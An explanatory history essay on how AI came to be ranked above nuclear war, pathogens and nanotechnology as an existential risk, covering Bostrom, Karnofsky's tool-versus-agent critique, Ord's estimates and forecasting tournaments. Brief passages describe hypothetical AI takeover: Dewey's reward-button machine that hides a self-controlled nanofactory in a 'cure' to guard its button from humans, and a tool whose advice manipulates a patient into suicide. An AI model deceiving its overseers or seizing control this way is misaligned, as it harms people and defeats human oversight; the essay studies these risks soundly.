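Yudkowsky wrote that there are no statistics on AI disasters as there are on asteroid strikes, and no precise theory that can rule them out, as there is for some physics accidents. He thought this made AI "more worrisome, not less". But on its own, the lack of data justifies only a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. To rank AI above nuclear war or engineered pathogens, an author also has to judge how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine, give it the wrong goal and fail to stop it.

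## Publications of 2010 to 2013 that put artificial intelligence first

Yudkowsky had already ranked AI above the other hazards in his 2008 chapter, drafted by 2006, and the 2008 survey had put it in joint first place for extinction. Over the next few years many more people wrote about the danger, but most argued only that it was serious. In 2012 Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, made the clearest claim that AI was the greatest hazard.

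Calling AI one of the gravest risks is easy to confuse with ranking it first. Someone who gives AI a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and engineered pathogens a 10 percent chance can still call AI one of the gravest dangers in the world. An author puts AI first only by placing it above the other hazards. Even then, "the most important risk" could mean the most likely, the hardest to survive, or the one where extra effort would do the most good.

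### Chalmers and the Singularity Institute, 2010 and 2011

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), best known for his work on consciousness, set out Good's argument in steps that other philosophers could accept or reject. He used "AI" for machines of at least human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI would arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, provided that nothing prevented intelligent beings from using their ability to build other intelligent beings. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

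Chalmers wrote that an intelligence explosion would be "one of the most important events in the history of the planet", whether its effects were good or bad. It might end poverty and cure every known disease, or end the human race, and he did not try to settle which was more likely. He mentioned nuclear war and grey goo mainly as things that could stop technological progress before AI arrives, and did not compare how dangerous they were. He thought even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was worth preparing for because so much was at stake. That is a good reason to take AI seriously, but it applies equally to any other hazard that could end humanity.

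The Singularity Institute worked only on AI, but its formal statements about the risk were modest. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues aimed to make the case for taking the risks of AI "seriously". In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute described its purpose as ensuring that the effects of advanced machine intelligence "are beneficial for society". Its focus on AI does not show that it ranked AI as the worst hazard, since an organisation can choose to work on a hazard because few others do or because its staff have the right skills.

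In *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), Salamon and Bostrom proposed to explain what assumptions would make an explosion plausible, what evidence supported them and why it mattered. They did not aim to compare AI with other hazards. Muehlhauser and Salamon published a chapter with the same main title in 2012, and Muehlhauser later referred readers to it for an analysis of when human-level AI might arrive. Muehlhauser and Helm cited the chapter and eight other works, including those of Joy, Posner, Yudkowsky and Chalmers, to support the claim that a self-improving machine with the wrong goals "could be disastrous". The literature had grown considerably since Bostrom's 2002 paper, but this claim still concerned how bad the outcome could be, not how AI compared with other risks.

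### Bostrom's answer to The Atlantic

In March 2012 the journalist Ross Andersen interviewed Bostrom for The Atlantic. According to an extract in *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, Bostrom said that "the biggest existential risks relate to certain future technological capabilities". He gave machine intelligence, molecular nanotechnology and synthetic biology as examples, so "biggest" describes the whole group.

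Andersen then asked Bostrom which technology worried him most. Bostrom began with biotechnology. He said anyone could already download the genetic sequences of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus, and machines that turn such sequences into real DNA were improving. He then called AI a major risk area in "the longer run". He was ordering the dangers by when he expected them, so he may have thought AI would eventually be the worst, but a reader who wanted a single answer would have concluded that engineered viruses worried him most.

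Bostrom also compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity had so far drawn white and grey balls, but might one day draw a black one, a discovery that nobody could survive or take back. He asked what would have happened if people could have made nuclear weapons by baking sand in a microwave oven. The comparison is a reason not to be too confident in any ranking, since the worst technology may be one that nobody has thought of.

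### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

The most influential criticism of these years came from Holden Karnofsky, who accepted that AI was dangerous. He was a founder of GiveWell, which looks for the charities where donations do the most good. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors. In an exchange with the institute, published by Open Philanthropy (2011), the questioner agreed that AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk, but said that people better placed to judge the institute's arguments mostly seemed to ignore them or disagree with them.

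Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted that May on Less Wrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, the post received more votes than any earlier article on the site.

Karnofsky questioned AI's rank, writing that it was not clear "whether other risks to humanity are closer". He also doubted that a very powerful machine would necessarily attack people. He argued that humans, though far more intelligent than mosquitoes, have not managed to get rid of them in the many places where they would like to, and might well prefer to make a deal with them if they could. But he said he would have found the institute's case strong if he had only had doubts like these.

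Karnofsky's main objections concerned whether the institute's work would help. The institute wanted to develop a theory of how to give a machine "Friendly" goals, meaning goals reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky imagined that it had built such a machine and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute switched the machine on. Cryptographers had been proving systems secure for decades and still made mistakes in the proofs, and the machine's designers would have to risk the world on a complicated theory without testing it first.

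He also thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant. Less general programs might change the world so much that any earlier theory became useless, or programmers might find that making a machine intelligent already meant making it do what they wanted. He said some of the institute's work seemed like "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". If both figures are right, the chance that the theory would matter and also work is below 1 percent.

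The figures are guesses and don't imply that AI is safe. Someone who expects even the most careful designers to cause a disaster has a strong reason to rank AI high, if she also expects people to build that kind of machine. Karnofsky's objection was mostly about whether this particular research could reduce the risk.

Karnofsky also had doubts about the institute as an organisation. It had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and in 2009 it lost about $119,000 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation because the stakes were so high. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too. But he thought reducing the risk of global catastrophe was a promising cause, and suggested that interested donors put money aside until they found a better organisation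 to support.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky also accused the institute of overlooking a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. An agent might do the same calculation, working out which action would maximise some quantity given the available data, but would then carry out the action itself. Google Maps has no goals, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked as a tool, and that a highly intelligent tool could help people design a safe agent and test it as they went.

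A tool in this sense is different from a confined dangerous machine. Andersen's *Omens*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, described a machine imagined by Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. The machine answers engineering questions because its goal is to have people press its reward button as often as possible. It behaves well for a long time. When someone asks it to cure a rare disease, it supplies a genetic sequence that actually builds a microscopic factory under its control, which it uses to protect the button from humans. Karnofsky would have called this machine an agent because it has a goal in the outside world, even though it can only answer questions.

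Two years earlier, Chalmers had considered a machine without goals of its own. He thought such a machine might be a useful first step, but that people would eventually build more independent ones anyway.

Karnofsky expected several replies and tried to answer them in advance.

| Reply | Karnofsky's answer |
|---|---|
| A machine that improves itself will become an agent | People could stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a better tool |
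| A tool would have to act in order to collect data | It could work with the data it has and tell people what else would be useful |
| Someone will build an agent to gain power | Anyone that reckless would ignore a theory of safe goals too, so security measures would help more |

On the last point, Muehlhauser wrote that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky could have agreed, since he also feared such a team. They disagreed about whether research on safe goals would make any difference to such a team.

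Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that a tool is easy to describe in English but hard to specify in mathematics. A program that explains its plans has to choose between possible explanations, and may do so by predicting how each would affect the user. He borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will die soon whatever he does. The patient gives up hope and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The program has only given advice, and its prediction was accurate.

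The example works because the program chooses its answer based on what the patient will do after reading it. Karnofsky could have replied that a tool should only report its calculation, but Yudkowsky pointed out that people might not understand the report. Deep Blue's full reason for a chess move is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold correctly. Google Maps is an unusually reassuring example because a driver can look at a map and see whether a route makes sense.

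Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares in microseconds, because asking a person would be too slow or add too little. He thought the same specialists would be useful for both tools and agents, much as someone who knows how to increase sales for an orange company could do so for a banana company. He thought the institute had not been negligent, because tools were not an obvious solution. Good and the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not proposed them, and the leading AI textbook did not mention the idea in its three and a half pages on the risks.

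Both men were partly right about what developers would build. Chatbots that answer questions became common first, and companies then turned the same models into agents because customers wanted them to do the work, not just describe it. The dispute also matters for judging the risk. If the most capable machines had remained simple tools, an AI disaster would have been less likely, and there would have been much less reason to put AI at the top of a list.

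### Muehlhauser's claim that AI came first

In his own reply to Karnofsky later in 2012, Muehlhauser called AI "the most important existential risk" for two main reasons. One was Yudkowsky's point that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from all the other hazards. Muehlhauser added that dealing with synthetic biology and nanotechnology but not AI would gain humanity only a few years or decades before the next dangerous technology arrived. His other reason was that AI was probably the first existential risk humanity would have to face.

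A safe superintelligence could protect people from other hazards, which is a reason to give AI a high priority whatever its rank. Suppose AI carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and all the other hazards together carry 15 percent. Eliminating the other hazards would remove 15 percentage points of risk, while building a safe superintelligence could remove all 20 if it arrived in time. A donor might therefore sensibly start with AI even though the other hazards together are three times as likely to kill everyone. The choice also depends on how hard each task is. If safe superintelligence is nearly impossible, the money would do more good elsewhere.

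Nuclear weapons had existed since 1945, so Muehlhauser's claim about timing seems to refer to the first hazard likely to cause human extinction. He thought that enough people would survive a nuclear war, an engineered plague or a supervolcano to keep the species going, but that a superintelligent machine could hunt down the survivors. His argument is about severity, which the answers to the 2008 survey also seem to reflect.

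He gave no probability for an AI disaster and said he could share only a tiny fraction of his evidence about timing in a blog post. He also did not say when he expected synthetic biology to become a threat to everyone, so he did not show that AI would come first. A few months earlier, Bostrom had given the opposite order in The Atlantic, with biotechnology in the nearer term and AI later. Both could be right if engineered viruses arrive before AI but leave survivors.

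Muehlhauser also wrote that only two organisations, his own and the Future of Humanity Institute, were doing much direct work on AI risk. Extra money can do more good in a neglected field because nobody has done the easiest work yet. But Karnofsky had already warned donors not to support an organisation just because it was the only one working on a cause they cared about.

Karnofsky did not find the ranking compelling. He replied that Muehlhauser had explained how beneficial it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. They also disagreed about the category. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks and doubted that existential risks were a sharply separate class. On this view, it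 matters less whether a disaster kills everyone or leaves some survivors, so Muehlhauser's argument from severity is much weaker.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom still did not put AI first in his most important paper of the period, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), which Global Policy published in 2013. He named advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence together as sources of significant risk. He also replaced his earlier categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He reported that people who had studied the question, relying heavily on subjective judgement, typically put the total existential risk for the century at 10 to 20 percent, below the 25 percent minimum he had given in 2002.

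The paper's main argument is about the value of reducing existential risk in general. If Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived 100 years, there would be 10 quadrillion future lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant concern for anyone trying to benefit humanity as a whole.

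Karnofsky disagreed with this conclusion. Even if Bostrom was right, his calculation cannot show which existential risk is the worst, because it raises the value of preventing extinction equally whether the cause is an engineered virus or a machine. It makes AI more important only in comparison with poverty, ordinary disease and disasters from which humanity would recover.

Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) differed over how much to worry about AI. In *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people?*, one researcher wrote that he was more worried about it than the others at FHI, and probably about as worried as the people at the Singularity Institute. He suspected that this was partly an accident of history, because he had come to FHI through an interest in AI while his colleagues had come through other subjects.

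Andersen asked Dewey directly whether AI was the most severe threat in the near term. Dewey answered, "Whether it's the biggest risk we face going forward, I'm not sure," and called the idea "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". Dewey specialised in machine superintelligence, so he had more reason than most of his colleagues to say yes.

These researchers' work was shifting toward AI faster than the claims they were willing to make about it. Muehlhauser reported in 2012 that the Future of Humanity Institute had concentrated on AI for the previous nine months and planned to continue for at least another year. Early that year Bostrom had begun a book surveying the existential risks of the near future. He told Andersen, whose essay appeared in February 2013 according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Appearances* (2013), that the chapter on AI grew so long he moved it into a separate document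 and decided to start there. The planned survey became a book about AI alone, although Bostrom had not said that AI was the greatest risk.

In 2012, Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking became advisers. The founders set up the centre to study other existential risks as well as AI.

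Tallinn was one of the Singularity Institute's largest donors, so he gave AI a high priority. In a discussion with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, he said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He admitted that the value of such research was hard to judge, because nobody knew when anyone would need it.

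Rees was less worried about AI than Tallinn, but more worried than he had been in 2004. In the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, he said that the people who should worry were the futurologists who believed in the singularity, but he was also concerned that computer networks might come to act like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare. He wanted robots to remain "idiot savants" that could calculate better than people but not outwit them. He expected machines with superhuman intellects within a few centuries, but did not accept that a singularity would happen by 2050. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer at the university, thought it highly ambitious to expect a machine with anything close to human creativity within 50 years. The centre gave the study of AI risk a respectable academic home, but its founding does not show that all three founders ranked AI first.

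### Barrat's book and Baum's review

James Barrat, an American documentary maker, published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, a popular book devoted to the danger of AI and based on interviews with researchers. Baum, who had reviewed the Oxford collection in 2009, discussed Barrat's book in a Scientific American article of the same name. He introduced the article as the case for and against the view that AI outranks climate change, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

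Barrat expected AI to end badly partly because dangerous AI would be easier to build than safe AI, and so would probably come first, and partly because companies and armed forces had strong reasons to keep developing it. These are arguments about probability, which Muehlhauser had largely left out of his two reasons. They support a high estimate for AI, but to rank it first Barrat would also have needed to show that extinction from the other hazards was less likely.

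Baum was "not so sure" that Barrat was right. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that Barrat had cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. These connections would have given him reasons to praise the book, which makes his doubts more credible.

He did think that AI could matter more than climate change, because the worst effects of warming would take centuries, while a transformative AI might arrive within a few decades, or even ten years, and make the climate irrelevant. Speed is a much weaker reason to rank AI above nuclear war, which could start at any time. Scientific American also published his view that a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact. But Bostrom had placed asteroids tenth out of eleven in 2002, so a hazard could easily be more likely than an asteroid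 impact and still rank far from first.

Baum compared AI to climate change as it stood in the 1970s and 1980s, when it worried only a few researchers. A small group can be right before everyone else notices, but small groups have also been wrong. He acknowledged that no scientific consensus supported concern about AI. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, and the general AI researchers he surveyed in 2009 disagreed about what would happen and when. He left open whether AI was the defining issue for humanity, but thought even a small chance of a major AI event justified serious attention.

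Baum's main criticism was that Barrat devoted only about half a chapter to what people could do about dangerous AI. Baum suggested that researchers should try to design safe AI and that governments should try to stop people from building dangerous AI, perhaps starting with a ban on high-frequency trading.

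## Why artificial intelligence moved to the top

AI was fourth on Bostrom's list in 2002 and tied for first in the 2008 survey. By 2013 a few writers ranked it above every other hazard, and that ranking has since become common among people who study existential risk. AI's rise among specialists was therefore short and nearly complete by 2008. Wider acceptance came later, and it is the only part of the change that events in the 2010s can explain.

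### Comparative estimates since 2013

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known recent ranking in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 for AI with the wrong goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that these figures show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". Errors within an order of magnitude could easily move engineered pandemics above AI, but probably not nuclear war.

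In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They exchanged arguments from June to October and could earn money for persuading one another. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, compared the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's estimates.

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: more than 10% of people die, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
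|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 9.05% | 1% |

Ord's column includes futures in which people survive but lose their long-term potential. In the tournament, extinction included any fall in the human population below 5,000. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

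Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI first for the worst outcomes, but they agreed on little else. Hadshar says they agreed on the ratios between the risks, but their estimates seem inconsistent with that. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is only about five times theirs. The superforecasters also ranked nuclear war and engineered pathogens in the opposite order from Ord.

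The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither group persuaded the other much. The absolute numbers may depend on how the question is worded. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. If the wording affects every hazard equally, their ranking would stay the same.

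ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviewed the hazards one by one without ranking them. He considered extinction from natural hazards extremely unlikely and thought nuclear war probably would not cause extinction directly. He was less definite about AI, reporting that many research leaders considered an AI takeover highly unlikely. He thought the greatest direct risk might come from technologies not yet developed. His review supports ranking AI above nuclear war more clearly than ranking it first.

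The newest comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June 2026. It covers catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent and from AI at 10 percent, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, the figure for AI falls to 2 percent and its share of the total to about 30 percent. Another hazard could then rank above AI, but the published results do not divide the remaining risk by cause.

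### The decline of nanotechnology

AI may have risen in the rankings partly because other risks dropped, and nanotechnology is the best example. In 2008, nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place as a cause of extinction. Ord did not give nanotechnology its own line in his table, and the 2022 tournament concentrated on AI, disease and nuclear weapons. Without nanotechnology in the rankings, AI could move from joint first to first even if nobody thought it had become more dangerous.

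The scientific dispute over nanotechnology began well before nanotechnology's decline. In September 2001 Richard Smalley, who had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American that Drexler's molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He said an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction, but the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

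In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, the journalist Rudy Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler wrote that his assemblers, like enzymes, would not need fingers to move whole reactive molecules into position. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, only machinery that brought molecules together at exactly the right place. Smalley thought this would usually produce the wrong reaction.

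Both men cared about the outcome for reasons beyond the chemistry. Smalley feared that talk of dangers would weaken public support for nanotechnology, and Drexler thought that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that the exchange "did not settle the matter" and that the two men seemed to be talking past each other.

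Smalley's objections do not seem to have changed the rankings quickly. Bostrom still listed nanotechnological weapons ahead of AI in his 2006 talk, before the 2008 survey. The objections may have discouraged new researchers from entering the field, which would have affected the rankings more slowly.

Drexler himself played down grey goo in June 2004, in a paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that systems that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient for manufacturing, so nobody would need to build a replicator that might escape. Treder (2004) said in the press release *Grey Goo in Perspective* that fear of runaway replicators was distracting people from more serious risks of molecular manufacturing. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, listed strategic competition among the neglected issues. They no longer emphasised an accident with replicators but still worried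 about an arms race.

Respondents in 2008 also rated nanotechnology accidents well below nanotechnology weapons. But Bostrom had made the same distinction in 2002, so the 2004 paper cannot have been the original reason for it.

Nanotechnology weapons lost their high ranking only after 2008, and possibly after 2013, when Bostrom still named nanotechnology alongside AI and biotechnology. No single discovery seems to have caused the decline. One likely reason is that nobody built a molecular assembler, while AI and genetic engineering kept producing results.

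Some of the fear of nanotechnology also became part of the fear of AI. Teams in the 2022 tournament listed nanobots, biological weapons and nuclear weapons among the means an AI might use to kill people. Someone who still believed in nanotechnological weapons could therefore count them as part of the risk from AI.

### Colliders, nuclear war and disease

Physics disasters lost attention too, but Bostrom had already ranked them below AI in 2002. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that safety studies of the Brookhaven collider in 1999 and 2000 gave probabilities of catastrophe ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. The main argument for safety, a comparison with cosmic rays, dates from 1983, and a 2008 review for the European laboratory CERN used it to conclude that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. These reviews help explain why later authors gave physics less space, but they could not have moved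 AI up the ranking.

Global warming could not have done so either, since Bostrom had placed it last. Asteroids were next to last, and telescope surveys have made them even less worrying. Astronomers have now traced the paths of about 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and Ord put the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

Nuclear war was the only one of these hazards that Bostrom had ranked above AI. Its lower position now rests mainly on the argument that some people would survive. There is no clear sign that scientists had discovered by 2008 that a nuclear war would be milder than they thought, and they still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, and a 2019 study that predicted less soot and a milder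 winter. Even the death toll in the 2022 estimate would leave close to three billion people alive.

Estimates of the chance that nuclear war would end humanity remain low, though they vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute compared estimates of 0.1 percent from Ord, 0.074 percent from superforecasters and 0.005 percent from Pamlin and Armstrong in 2015. All three are below the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord thought the risk of nuclear war had increased since Russia invaded Ukraine. Nuclear war can therefore become more likely and still rank below AI as a cause of extinction.

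The decline of other hazards cannot explain why many authors still put AI above engineered pathogens, because concern about engineered pathogens has grown. In 2024, for example, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", artificial organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria.

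### Better arguments

The arguments for AI risk became much more precise between 2006 and 2012, when Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom explained how a machine could do harm without being hostile to people. This probably helped philosophers and computer scientists take the subject seriously, and it gave authors more to write about.

The precision of the arguments about AI explains its rank less well. Bostrom ranked AI fourth in 2002 based on a very short argument. By 2012 he had worked out much of the theory himself, yet he still did not say that AI was the greatest risk. The 2008 survey respondents might have read Omohundro's paper or Yudkowsky's chapter, but Sandberg and Bostrom did not report what had influenced the respondents.

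The 2022 tournament was a partial test of how far arguments can move people. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, but the arguments may have been discussed too little to persuade them. Peter McCluskey, the blogger who had wanted more about AI from Posner in 2005, took part as a superforecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his complaint that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He had the most success with someone who thought it was a mystery how a machine could understand causes. McCluskey pointed them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and they began to think the problem might be solvable.

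Good arguments could have more effect over several years than they did in a crowded tournament. They may also have worked by attracting new people instead of converting old opponents, which the tournament could not show.

### Progress in AI itself

The specialists moved towards AI during a period when the AAAI panel described progress as somewhat disappointing. In the autumn of 2012 a neural network built at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers soon adopted its methods. That success came too late to explain the specialists' move. The survey was four years old by then, Bostrom had begun writing about AI at length early that year, and his institute had already been concentrating on the subject for months.

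Progress in AI is a much better explanation for what happened outside that group. Selman's remark that many AI researchers had changed their minds dates from about 2014. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a later survey of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. In 2023 many leading technologists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

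Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6 to 15 percent between the summers of 2022 and 2023, the period when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their estimate for a global catastrophe of any kind rose from 30 to 38 percent, so AI could account for the whole increase.

The tournament's organisers contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, and most had not changed their views. Some of the forecasters' predictions about AI already looked too cautious. The superforecasters' median prediction was that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $63 million.

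Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the disagreement. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that machines able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times as high, so the two groups must also have disagreed about what such machines would do.

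The 2026 survey is also a reason not to attribute too much to recent progress. Its median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 assuming rapid progress, while the AI experts in 2022 had given 12 percent without that assumption. The panels were different, so the small fall means little, but specialists' estimates show no sign of a large rise.

### A small circle of writers and donors

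A few people had an unusually large influence on the early literature. Bostrom wrote the 2002 list, co-edited the Oxford volume, helped run the 2008 survey and directed the institute where Ord later worked. Yudkowsky wrote the volume's AI chapter, co-founded the Singularity Institute and started the discussion site Less Wrong in 2009. The investor Peter Thiel was an important early donor to the Singularity Institute, and Tallinn was an important later one.

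Beard and Torres trace this concentration to the values of the field's founders. The technologies that transhumanists were counting on, including AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, could also destroy humanity, so transhumanists had a strong reason to study their dangers. Beard and Torres think this kept early research focused on a small number of technological risks. Their account would help explain why Bostrom ranked nanotechnology and AI so far above global warming, but not why AI later passed nanotechnology, since both appealed to many of the same people.

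These values could also have made the founders underestimate the danger, because someone who longs for superintelligence has a reason to believe that it will be safe. But an organisation that raises money to make AI safe has a reason to emphasise the risk. Without knowing which pressure was stronger, we cannot infer from people's motives alone that they ranked AI too high.

Funding grew after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Its members compare causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. According to Beard and Torres, many chose AI because they thought extra money and researchers would achieve more there than in better-funded fields, not necessarily because they considered it the most likely cause of disaster. The movement supported the older institutes and helped start new ones, which gave AI more space in the literature.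 But most of this money came too late to affect the 2008 survey.

Forecasters outside the movement reasoned similarly about neglected causes. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. When they divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on these risks, their answers after the tournament gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI.

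Beard and Torres also suggest that some researchers may have withheld criticism of the movement for fear of losing resources. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a related complaint from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who argue that transhumanism heavily influences Bostrom's picture of a desirable future and that most people would not share that picture. Other critics say concern for humanity as a whole distracts from disasters that already affect marginalised and indigenous peoples.

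This history doesn't show that AI is safe, because an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Beard and Torres accept that the early researchers' unusual values do not necessarily undermine their claims. The scientists who warned about nuclear weapons after 1945 were also a small group, including some who had built the bomb.

Agreement among five people about a risk is much stronger evidence if each investigated it separately than if four learned the answer from the fifth. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Ord's total of 1 in 6 is close to the 2008 survey's 19 percent. But Ord worked at the institute that had run the survey, so the match adds little evidence.

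The tournament included people less closely connected to that circle. According to a comment on the institute's announcement that quotes the report, 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities than the experts but still ranked AI first for extinction, which suggests that membership of the movement was not the main reason for putting it first.

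The same commenter gives the experts' median for extinction caused by nuclear war as 0.55 percent. Their 3 percent for AI is a little over five times that, almost the same ratio as among the superforecasters. The experts, who had closer ties to effective altruism, were more pessimistic about both hazards, but there is little sign that they rated AI especially high relative to nuclear war. The test is imperfect, because the two groups spent months discussing the risks together and the experts who volunteered may have been unusually worried.

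Organisations outside the circle can produce very different lists. The Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy started the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and AI in military decision-making, but leaves out the runaway superintelligence that worried Bostrom. The list may differ because different people chose the risks, or because they were concerned with global catastrophes in general and not mainly with extinction.

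### From deaths to extinction

The superforecasters' answers help distinguish between those two possibilities, because the same people estimated the risk of mass death and the risk of extinction. They rated nuclear war much more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI much more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. AI can therefore move from second place to first when the question changes from mass death to extinction, even if nobody changes their mind about how dangerous it is.

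Dividing the median for extinction by the median for mass death, as with the 2008 survey, gives about 1 in 6 for AI, 1 in 54 for nuclear war and 1 in 80 for engineered pathogens. The pattern resembles the one from 2008, although that survey used a lower death toll as its threshold for a disaster.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested the same reason for this as Muehlhauser had in 2012, that AI could hunt down survivors. Some forecasters doubted this, since millions of people live in remote places and a machine might have little reason to make the effort to kill them. If they are right, focusing on extinction gives much less reason to rank AI above other risks.

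Beard and Torres describe the shift in focus to extinction and lost potential as a break with earlier work, which had dealt more with the people a disaster would kill. For someone who counts future lives as Bostrom did, a war that kills five billion people but leaves humanity able to recover is a far smaller loss than a disaster that kills everyone.

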